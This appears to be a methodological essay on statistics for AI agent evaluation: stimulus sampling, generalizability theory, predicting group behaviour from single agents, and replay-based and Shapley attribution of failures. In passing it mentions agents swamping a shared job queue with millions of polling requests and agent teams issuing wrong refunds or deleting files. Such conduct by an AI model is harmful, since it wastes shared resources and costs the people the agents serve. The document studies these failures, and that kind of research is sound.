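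Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that ignoring the variation between them can, in extreme cases, raise the rate of false positives at least tenfold. A test meant to be wrong 5% of the time would then be wrong at least half the time. Even so, psychologists went on ignoring it. Judd, Westfall and Kenny's *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found the same problem in studies that show people photographs of faces, and proposed a general solution called a mixed model with crossed random factors. For an experiment on agents, it could be written as

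outcome = *m* + *p* + *s* + (*t* + *t*_p + *t*_s)*x* + noise,

where *x* is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. The terms *p* and *s* let some personas and scenarios produce more cooperation than others. The effect of interest is *t*, while *t*_p and *t*_s let that effect vary by persona and scenario. Leaving out *t*_p would bring back the overconfident interval of 8 to 12 points, because the differences between the five personas would no longer count as uncertainty about *t*.

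An experiment with only one persona per condition can't be repaired this way. Wells and Windschitl (1999) call testing several instances of a category "stimulus sampling", and consider it necessary whenever the instances might differ. A tester who represents "ruthless" with one paragraph of instructions has sampled only one instance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares taking one output per prompt to the same mistake, because chance differences between outputs then look like effects of the prompt.

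These calculations do not make a handful of personas representative. The wider interval assumes that the five personas are like a random draw from the personas of interest, but testers usually write them or take them from a convenient source. If all five describe office workers, the interval applies at best to office workers.

### Generalizability theory

In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues worked out a broader version of this reasoning for educational tests, called generalizability theory. The researcher first decides what to measure, such as a pupil's writing ability, and then lists the conditions that could have been different, such as the essay question and the examiner. The researcher then runs an initial study to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each condition, and uses the estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more questions or more examiners.

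Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Their central question is whether a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or of scaffold, the software around the model. For a benchmark with *n*_i tasks and *n*_a scaffolds, they define reliability as

V_M / (V_M + V_MI/*n*_i + V_MA/*n*_a + V_rest/(*n*_i*n*_a)).

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MI and V_MA are the variances of the interaction effects, which capture how much models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks (V_MI) or with particular scaffolds (V_MA). Effects that help every model equally are left out because they don't change how the models rank.

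For example, if V_M and V_MA are 1, V_MI is 2 and V_rest is 3.3, the formula gives a reliability of 0.64 with 50 tasks and two scaffolds. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises reliability only to 0.66, but using six scaffolds with the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.82.

Real leaderboards show a similar pattern. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.10 to the reliability for models. Using all nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise that reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

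The individual figures are uncertain because most of these benchmarks used only two scaffolds and the rest used three. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The limit on how much adding tasks can help follows from the formula and doesn't depend on these estimates.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines another condition that could have been different, the AI judge that scores the results. For a set of safety ratings, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, disagreements between judges over particular items for another 17%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In two applications, standard errors that ignored such choices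 were 53% to 70% too small.

Messing also shows why collecting more data can make this worse. He had AI judges score answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. The target value was the average over all three judges and five prompts, so the test measured agreement with that panel, not with the human voters. When one judge scored 100 matches using one prompt, the usual 95% interval contained the target roughly 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, it contained the target only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that one judge's scores. Many tests of interacting agents, including the simulated towns, also rely on a single AI judge or classifier.

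Messing treats prompts as a random sample but judges as fixed, because evaluators usually choose their judges deliberately. Testers of interacting agents also have to decide whether opponents are fixed or a sample. If an agent will only ever work with two known opponents, they are fixed, and the tester should use the budget for repeated runs with them. If the agent could meet any opponent, the ones tested are a sample, and adding new opponents is more valuable than repeating runs with the same ones.

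A pilot can show how much more valuable. Imagine that one finds that the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 10 points across personas, 8 across opponents, and 20 between one matched pair of runs and the next. With *P* personas, *O* opponents and 120 matched pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is 100/*P* + 64/*O* + 400/120:

| Personas | Opponents | Repeats of each combination | Standard error |
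|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 8.3 points |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 6.3 points |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 points |

All three designs need the same number of runs, but the last has about half the error of the first. The pilot still needs repeats of each combination to measure the noise.

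## Whether individual behaviour predicts what a group will do

Testing an agent with more personas and opponents gives a better estimate of how it behaves, but researchers disagree about whether even a good estimate can predict what a large group of agents will do.

### Two views of where safety lies

On one view, safety is a property of the whole population of agents, so tests of single models cannot certify it. In a group, other agents write much of what an agent reads, and they may lead it into situations that no tester anticipated. Agents also respond to each other's responses, so a small tendency can grow into a large one. Some harms occur only when there are many agents. In one Anthropic experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and set up programs that polled it 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. A single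 agent polling at that rate might have done no harm.

The opposing view is that a group consists only of agents and the rules for passing messages between them, so testers who knew how each agent responds to every situation could compute what the group would do. Single-agent tests would then remain the basis of safety work, and testers could reuse the results for different groups. A test of 50 copies of one model covers only that group, and testers would have to repeat it for 25 copies working with 25 agents from another company.

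In a closed simulation, the group's behaviour by construction depends only on the members' responses, the rules and chance. The practical disagreement is about how many situations a tester has to cover and whether the usual tests cover the ones that matter.

### Unbiased agents in biased groups

The best-known evidence for testing groups comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The agents were in groups of 24, and those in each group all ran on the same model. In randomly chosen pairs, each agent picked a letter, Q or M. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a group.

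An agent with no memories had no clear preference between the two letters. Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But for all four models tested, groups settled on one letter more often than the other in 40 runs per model.

The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. After one encounter, Llama agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, which still favoured neither letter. After two encounters, they chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely memories. Agents that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had failed with Q, then M, went back to Q in only 45.1%. Once M was slightly ahead, more agents succeeded with it and kept using it.

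Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that alignment must also be tested at the group level. Their table weakens that conclusion, because they found the source of the bias by questioning one agent at a time. The agents showed no overall preference with an empty memory or after one encounter, but testing single agents with memories of two encounters would have revealed the preference for M.

### Computing the group from its members

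In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) predicted group behaviour from individual behaviour. Agents chose between two words and could remember up to five encounters, which allows 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured a model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulated groups that drew their choices from those probabilities. The simulated groups closely matched groups of live agents, although the probabilities were measured without any group data.

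This made it possible to study groups of any size with little compute. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same first preferences, yet groups of agents running two of the models favoured "her" and groups running the other two favoured "his". Larger groups were also more predictable. In most cases, above a certain size, every run ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

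These results support both sides, since an agent's first choice predicted the group's behaviour poorly but its full set of responses predicted it very well. However, the game allowed only 1,365 situations, while agents that write freely to one another can produce far more messages than anyone could test. For those agents, a tester needs a simpler description of how they respond.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a curve with two parameters. Let *m* be the group's current opinion, from −1 if everyone holds opinion B to +1 if everyone holds opinion A. A standard curve of this type gives an agent's chance of choosing A as

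½[1 + tanh(*βm* + *h*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *β* is the pull of the majority and *h* is the agent's own bias. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.3. An agent that sees an evenly split group chooses A 65% of the time. In a large group where everyone starts with B, however, only about 5% choose A once the group has settled. The agents are the same in both cases, and the majority holds them to an opinion that each would otherwise tend to reject.

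The study fitted such curves for three models in groups of 20 to 500. The curves kept the same shape at every size, but the pull of the majority stayed level or rose in larger groups, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups may therefore get stuck more easily, and a curve measured with 20 agents would need some correction to describe 500.

### Rules fitted to groups

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, let agents exchange written messages. Groups of 32 agents, each with its own persona, discussed a two-answer mathematics question or a political statement for eight rounds. A network determined who wrote to whom and labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly. The fitted rule gives an agent's chance of answering "yes" in the next round as

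σ(*w*₁*F* + *w*₂*U* + *g*).

*F* adds up the friendly neighbours' answers, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no, and *U* does the same for unfriendly neighbours. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how strongly the agent responds to each kind, and *g* is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The function σ turns the sum into a probability.

El and colleagues also tested a group of 64 agents in which each of the 32 personas appeared twice, once on GPT-5.6 Sol and once on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They fitted the rule on half of the questions and used it to predict the other half. They scored predictions by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agents that changed their answers and agents that didn't, because changes are rare. Predicting that no agent will change its answer in the next round gets a score of 50%.

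| Prediction for the 64 agents | Political, next round | Political, all rounds | Mathematics, next round | Mathematics, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent changes its answer | 50.0% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Agents respond to the group average | 57.3% | 56.3% | 75.0% | 70.9% |
| Agents respond to their own neighbours | 81.9% | 70.4% | 80.0% | 67.4% |

For the "all rounds" columns, the rule starts from the agents' first answers and generates all the later ones. This is the better test of whether individual responses predict what a group will do, because errors can build up. The neighbour rule is clearly useful on this test, but on mathematics it does worse than a rule that ignores the network.

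The result gives only limited support for single-agent testing, because El and colleagues fitted the rule to agents already acting in this group, on this network, and then predicted the same group's behaviour on new questions. They did not measure the two models separately and predict how they would behave together. The rule's inputs also don't include which model runs each agent. In another test, a rule fitted to GPT-4o-mini agents on random networks predicted the next round with 85% to 98% accuracy on three other kinds of network, which suggests that the rule describes the agents and not only one arrangement of them.

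Chance also limits how well any rule can predict an outcome. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. For groups of 32, the rule did better at predicting how often each type of outcome occurred, such as a switch of majority. Its predictions were off by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics.

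### How much of an agent's influence belongs to the agent

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, asked whether some agents sway their neighbours more than others do. Groups of 48 agents judged 20 medical statements over ten rounds, on 32 different networks. An agent's influence was how far its neighbours moved in its direction in the round after it changed its belief, minus how far randomly chosen agents moved that way. The table gives the share of the variance in influence that the statistical model assigned to agents and to networks:

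| Group | Agent | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 0% | 0.40% |
| One model, random roles | 0.81% | 0.69% |
| General and specialist models, random roles | 5.75% | 2.42% |
| General and specialist models, matching roles | 2.95% | 2.25% |

Even in the third row, agents and networks together account for only about 8% of the variation. The rest came from the statement under discussion or was unexplained. Each agent kept the same model, role and place in its network for all 20 statements, so the agent share combines the effects of all three. The network share covers only differences between whole networks. As with other variance shares, a different selection of models could change these numbers a lot, and every model here was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

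The most accurate predictions of group agreement used only an agent's current belief and the mix of beliefs in the group. When specialist models were present, these predictions missed the share of agents holding the most common belief by seven to nine points on average. Predictions of a particular agent's belief were most accurate when they included that agent's model and role. A tester may therefore be able to forecast a group's level of agreement without knowing much about its members. However, Savcisens and colleagues tested these predictions on new runs of the same statements and networks, which is easier than predicting results for unfamiliar ones.

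### Lost variety, with and without a group

Some apparent group effects can occur without a group. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three agents talk without a set topic for 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from where it had started. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range.

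Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including mixing models from different developers, changing the prompts and adding agents, but none reliably restored variety. Training a model to produce diverse output made separate runs less alike, but only because each run degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Most conditions had just three runs per model, so the study could have missed modest improvements.

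They also ran one model alone, feeding its own output back to it, and it showed the same early movement followed by a slowdown. This pattern therefore does not require influence between agents. A single-agent test could reveal it if it ran for long enough, but a few replies would not be enough.

### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's experiments provide the strongest evidence that ordinary single-agent tests can miss differences between models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts for the better one were scattered among individual agents. The experiments changed only the model, replacing it for all four agents at once, and ran 400 episodes with each model.

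When one agent had all the facts, every model chose correctly almost every time, so the models would have scored nearly the same on a test of individual reasoning. In groups, Mythos 5 reached a correct majority in about 85% of episodes and the other models in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would have reached a correct majority in 31%.

The experiment doesn't establish that the failure exists only in groups. Agents may have kept their facts to themselves, or shared them and been ignored. Researchers could measure each step separately by testing single agents with scripted partners. If an agent mentions a decisive fact in 50% of discussions and its partners accept it in 60% of those, multiplying the two rates predicts success in 30% of groups. If the groups match that figure, better single-agent tests would have been enough to predict the result.

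In another experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game. Anthropic varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions about how to organise. The share of proposed code changes that agents merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. A test with ten agents would have understated how badly the older models coordinate in large numbers.

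Other comparisons changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of working together. A swarm of 45 coordinating Mythos Preview agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. But the swarm produced about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had assigned places to look. Within those places, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient.

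Similar behaviour within a swarm doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They ran on the same model and started at the same time, so they may have chosen it independently. Asking a single agent for a name in 30 fresh runs would show whether agents choose that name without contact with each other.

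### Varying the mixture

Researchers could test the dispute more directly by measuring two models separately and in pairs, predicting how groups containing both will behave, and then running those groups. They would raise the share of agents running the second model in steps from none to all. They would keep group size, personas and rules fixed, and rotate the models across personas. Emergence World can't serve as this test because it had only one mixed town, where each model had different roles.

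Suppose a round robin gives these cooperation rates: A with A 80%, A with B 40%, B with A 30%, and B with B 20%. If agents in a large group meet at random and a share *s* of them run on model B, the pairs predict a cooperation rate of

(1 − *s*)[80(1 − *s*) + 40*s*] + *s*[30(1 − *s*) + 20*s*].

A cruder prediction draws a straight line between a group that is all A and one that is all B. With invented results for the groups:

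| Share of model B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight line** | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| **Prediction from pairs** | 80% | 59% | 43% | 29% | 20% |
| **Observed in groups** | 80% | 76% | 31% | 22% | 20% |

The groups depart from both predictions, and cooperation drops sharply between 25% and 50% B agents. The tester would next run more mixtures in that range. Reporting the two models' cooperation rates separately also helps, because the overall rate can fall if the group contains more B agents or if the A agents change their behaviour.

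The closest existing experiment mixes live agents with scripted ones. After a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Group size and memory length also differed between those two extremes, so the contrast between models is less clear than it looks.

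An individual's response curve can predict a threshold, so a threshold is not in itself evidence against single-agent tests. For example, the curve above, with *β* = 2 and no bias, predicts one for a large group that has settled on B. If 15% of the members are scripted to always choose A, about 12% of the others end up choosing A. If 16% are scripted, about 98% do. Just above the threshold, the change takes dozens of rounds even if every agent updates in each round. A test that stopped after 30 rounds, as most of those by Flint Ashery and colleagues did, could miss the change and overestimate the threshold.

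### What a failed prediction would mean

In the invented example, the results from pairs predict 59% cooperation when a quarter of the agents run on model B, but the groups reach 76%. If the gap is larger than chance would produce, behaviour in pairs is not enough to predict how these groups behave. A developer who had tested only pairs would then underestimate cooperation in the groups, which is a good reason to test groups before releasing a model that will work in them.

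Single-agent tests might still be able to predict the result despite this failure. Model A might keep cooperating as long as most of its recent partners cooperated, a tendency that never appears when it meets the same partner every time. The tester could look for this by giving single agents histories with different shares of defection, then use their responses to make a new prediction. If predictions kept failing as the histories grew richer, the case for relying on group tests would be stronger. Even then, the predictions might have failed because the single-agent tests left out a relevant situation that nobody had thought to include.

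Some failures have simpler causes. The prompt for pairs may differ from the prompt for groups, for example by calling the other player an opponent. Averages can also mislead near a threshold. The 31% in the table could be the average of runs that all ended near 31%, or of runs where three in ten ended at 80% and the rest at 10%. The tester therefore needs many runs of each mixture and should compare the predicted spread of outcomes with the observed one.

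A successful prediction is most convincing if the tester made it before running the groups. Even then, it applies only to the environment tested. A prediction that works when sellers can see only each other's public prices may fail once they can also communicate privately.

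## Explaining one particular outcome: replays and shared responsibility

Suppose a team of agents refunds a customer who was owed nothing. Experiments on what usually causes wrong refunds can't show what caused this one. To find out, a tester has to replay the run with one thing changed and see whether the agents still issue the refund.

### Going back to the moment before

The tester restores everything as it stood just before a chosen step, including files, accounts, every agent's memory and undelivered messages. The tester then changes one thing, such as an action, a tool result, or the model used for one agent from that step on, and lets all the agents continue on their own. The tester can also change nothing and let the agent decide again, as *Causal Agent Replay* does.

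*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built on this procedure. A single agent does back-office work for a simulated online shop, and it succeeds only if all the refunds, stock changes and emails are right. Other models read a failed run, and each proposes one replacement action. The benchmark then reruns the original agent five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action, which serves as a placebo.

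In one failed run, the agent refunded a customer correctly for late deliveries but then sent an incomplete email at step 43. These are three of the proposed repairs:

| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

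Changing the refund caused failures in runs that might otherwise have succeeded. With the original refund, the agent then wrote a new email, and three of the five runs succeeded.

### Why one rerun is not enough

Someone who restored that run at step 42, made an irrelevant change and reran it once would have had roughly a 60% chance of success, and could easily have credited the change with that success. Across the benchmark's 62 failed runs, reruns from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction.

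*CausalFlow* (2026) has no such placebo in its scoring rule. It counts a step as causal if at least one of several replacements for that step turns failure into success. If an agent has a 27.7% chance of recovering from a step anyway, then with five useless replacements the rule would still count the step as causal 80% of the time.

Even with a placebo, two sets of five reruns give only a rough answer, because the standard error of the difference can be as large as 32 percentage points. With 100 reruns in each set, it is at most 7 percentage points.

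Using the same random draws for both versions of a run reduces the noise further. A computer's random choices come from a stream of numbers, which the tester can reuse. Suppose the original action leads to failure whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5, and the replacement leads to failure whenever it falls below 0.4. With separate draws and 100 reruns of each version, the 10-percentage-point difference in failure rates has a standard error of 7 points. With shared draws, the two versions end differently only when the number lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and the standard error drops to 3 points.

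Fresh random draws show how often runs from this point end badly, while reusing the original run's draws shows what would have happened in that run. With language models, however, the draws soon stop corresponding between the two versions, because once their text differs, the same random number may select an unrelated word. Hosted models can also give different outputs for the same input even with random sampling turned off, although *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

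A replay can differ from the original run because the environment makes random draws of its own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state with the same seed always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the random stream, and adding it made every copy match the original run.

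A script chose the actions in that experiment and the final score never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a mismatch would affect AI agents. It does show that comparing copies with one another is a poor check, so the tester should first replay the run unedited and compare it with the original.

### Finding the step that mattered

Rerunning from an early step also reruns every later step. Suppose an agent reads a request, decides at random whether to refund it, and then makes the payment. In this run, it wrongly decided to give a refund. Rerunning from the decision lowers the chance of a wrong refund from 100% to 50%. Rerunning from the reading step also lowers it to 50%, even though nothing was wrong with the reading, because the agent decides again. Rerunning from the payment leaves the chance at 100%.

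*Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which having the agent decide again still has a statistically detectable effect. In this example, that step is the decision. The result can depend on the number of reruns, because a late step with a small effect will look irrelevant with too few reruns.

A tester can also edit an agent's memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on repeated social dilemmas in which one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% after nearly all of its 80-round history was replaced with invented cooperative rounds. In another experiment, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a message from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as the model's own earlier thought. In a team of agents, testers could use this kind of edit to separate the effect of a message's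 content from the effect of who sent it.

Editing an agent's memory does not undo what happened in the world. If an agent deleted a file, removing the deletion from its memory leaves it looking for a file that no longer exists. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the tester has to replay the run from a point before it happened.

### When two agents share the cause

Changing one agent at a time can mislead when two agents cause a failure together. Suppose agent A checks whether refund requests are genuine and agent B approves the payments. Each can be careful or risky, and many reruns from the start give these chances of a wrong refund:

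| | B careful | B risky |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **A risky** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the run under investigation, both agents were risky. Making only A careful lowers the chance of the outcome from 0.9 to 0.2, a drop of 0.7. Making only B careful lowers it to 0.1, a drop of 0.8. The two drops add up to 1.5, more than the total risk of 0.9. If both agents start out careful, making only A risky adds 0.1 and making only B risky adds 0.2, for a total of 0.3. The remaining 0.6 is an interaction effect that occurs only when both agents are risky, so making one agent careful at a time counts it twice.

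The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids the double counting. It takes every order in which the agents could have become risky and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes risky, then B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B becomes risky, then A | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.5** |

The shares add up to 0.9, and each agent's share is its own separate effect plus half of the interaction effect. Ten agents can already be careful or risky in 1,024 combinations, so with many agents researchers usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders. *Causal Agent Replay* tried this on an artificial process that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong. It estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

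### What the Shapley rule assumes

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, adapt to agents:

- The shares add up to the total effect.
- An agent that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
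- An agent's share depends only on what it adds to each possible group of the others, and never falls if those additions grow.

These conditions leave two choices to the tester. One is which alternative to compare each agent's behaviour with. Suppose the realistic alternative to the risky B is an average B. With an average B, the chance of a wrong refund is 0.1 if A is careful and 0.6 if A is risky. The total to divide is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the Shapley values are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The larger share has moved from B to A, although the agents' behaviour is the same.

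The tester also decides what counts as a separate cause. Suppose B is risky only because it combines a certain model with a certain persona, and the tester lists the model and the persona as two causes alongside A. With the original figures, A, the model and the persona each get 0.3. A's share has fallen from 0.4 because the tester described B in more detail.

The shares also divide a risk, so they don't measure how likely it is that this refund, which did go wrong, would have gone right with a careful A. In 100 runs with two risky agents, 90 end badly, and with a careful A only 20 would. If those 20 are all among the 90, A's riskiness was necessary in 70 of the 90 bad runs, or 78%. If as few of them as possible are, it was necessary in 80, or 89%. The same reasoning gives 89% to 100% for B. So each agent's riskiness was probably necessary for this refund to go wrong, and neither fact reduces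 the other agent's part in it.

Blame also depends on what each agent could have known and what its job was. If A lied to B about the request, most people would blame A more. If B's job was to catch A's mistakes, they might blame B more. The four chances in the table could be the same in both cases.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also change the outcome by changing what other agents do next. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate this effect from the one that passes through the environment. In their example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can overrule it. The treatment failed, but they estimate it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and chosen vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation.

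They split that effect by comparing three versions of the run:

| Treatment the patient responds to at step 10 | Later decisions by the AI and clinician | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The agents' later decisions account for 0.374 of the effect and the patient's physical response for the remaining 0.446. The scenario in the middle row could not happen in a real hospital, but a simulation can calculate its outcome.

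The order of the changes matters here too. Changing the agents' decisions first puts any interaction effect between the agents and the environment into the environment's share. In the refund example, this would be like giving A 0.1 and B 0.8 instead of splitting the 0.6 equally. Triantafyllou and colleagues do use the Shapley value to divide the agents' share between the AI and the clinician.

They suggest the split could help assign blame. A clinician might be expected to foresee how a drug affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will change its later recommendations. Leaving out the AI's part would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame. This requires a judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen, which the causal calculation does not provide.

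Another of their experiments shows that an agent's score can be misleading. A language model told two software agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the language model changed its delivery instruction, and the agent followed it. The language model still scored zero, because the method credits agents whose own actions pass the effect on to the environment, and the language model could only give instructions. A manager agent that gives a harmful order could therefore receive no share of the responsibility.

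Triantafyllou and colleagues also try to keep the chance factors from the original run fixed. Nobody can observe how the same factors would have affected the patient under another treatment, so the method depends on an assumption about this. Other assumptions can fit the recorded data equally well but give different answers.

### Finding the error in a log

Replays need working copies of the environment and the original models, which investigators may not have, as with the Hugging Face incident. Often they have only a log. The source of a failure can be hard to find in a log because a made-up fact or a wrong tool call can pass through several agents before anything visibly fails (Qi, Ma et al., 2026, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*).

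Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their Who&When benchmark has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Newer methods do much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. They compared this with simply showing a model the whole log and asking for the error. Both methods used the model GLM-5.2 here:

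| | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who&When, plain question** | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| **Who&When, DeFA** | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| **Who&When Pro, plain question** | 67.4% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| **Who&When Pro, DeFA** | 85.4% | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

On the older benchmark, DeFA finds the exact step nearly three times as often as the plain question does, but the two methods are only three points apart if an answer within three steps counts as correct. The plain question usually leads to the right part of the log, which may be enough for someone who will read that part anyway.

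In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to locate errors in a log using a language model's internal activity as it processes that log. The network found the exact step in 45.4% of Who&When's failures from automatically generated systems, 33.3% of those from hand-built systems, and 91.4% of failures in Who&When Pro.

Scores are higher on the newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), partly because its failures are artificial. Each of its 12,326 failures was made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error, which can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple word-based classifier could pick out the injected error in 95% to 100% of failures from two of the benchmark's agent systems. The classifier looked at each step's reasoning in isolation, so it could not have checked whether a step contradicted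 an earlier one. ReCast's score of 91.4% may be partly due to such traces, since its training data for that test came from the same benchmark.

The position of the labels can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. Most of the failures came from customer-service agents that gave up while success was still possible, so by convention the label went on the step where they gave up. A replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did hardly better than chance.

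### Why a label is not yet an effect

The "decisive error" in these benchmarks is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition is causal, but the people who labelled Who&When judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without making the correction and rerunning the agents. Such judgements vary from person to person. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps that led to failure and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

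The definition also assumes that one step should get the label. In the refund example, correcting either agent would usually have prevented the mistake, so the label goes to whichever acted first. If each agent's error had been enough by itself to cause the mistake, correcting only one would not have prevented it, and no step would qualify.

Injecting an error is closer to an experiment, but it still needs a control, because a run that succeeded once might fail when it continues from the same point with no error added. If it fails 30% of the time without the error and 80% with it, the error raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points, and some of the labelled failures would have happened anyway.

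Rerunning replaces the judgement with a measurement. In Canale and Soulis's tests, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, proposed actions that raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. If they had instead scored models by a label, using the step that most of the other models chose, GPT-6 Astra would have moved from eighth place to first. This change in ranking is weak evidence, because none of the differences between models' replay scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effects of the replacements are stronger evidence. Replacements at the most popular step raised success by 48.1 points, and replacements at other steps raised it by 30.5. The popular step was usually a good guess, but scoring by the label would have counted many useful repairs as wrong.

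Saving a failed run by substituting a better action doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure. A very good action late in a run can make up for a much earlier mistake, as when an agent notices a wrong refund and reverses it. To find the cause, the tester should replace the suspect action with what the agent would ordinarily have done. The tester should separately check whether a better action could have saved the run.

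Log reading and reruns work best together. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's benchmark averaged 66 steps. Testing every step with 50 reruns of a replacement action and 50 of the original would take 6,600 reruns for an average failure. If a model first reads the log and picks out three likely steps, 300 reruns are enough, but any cause the model overlooked goes untested.
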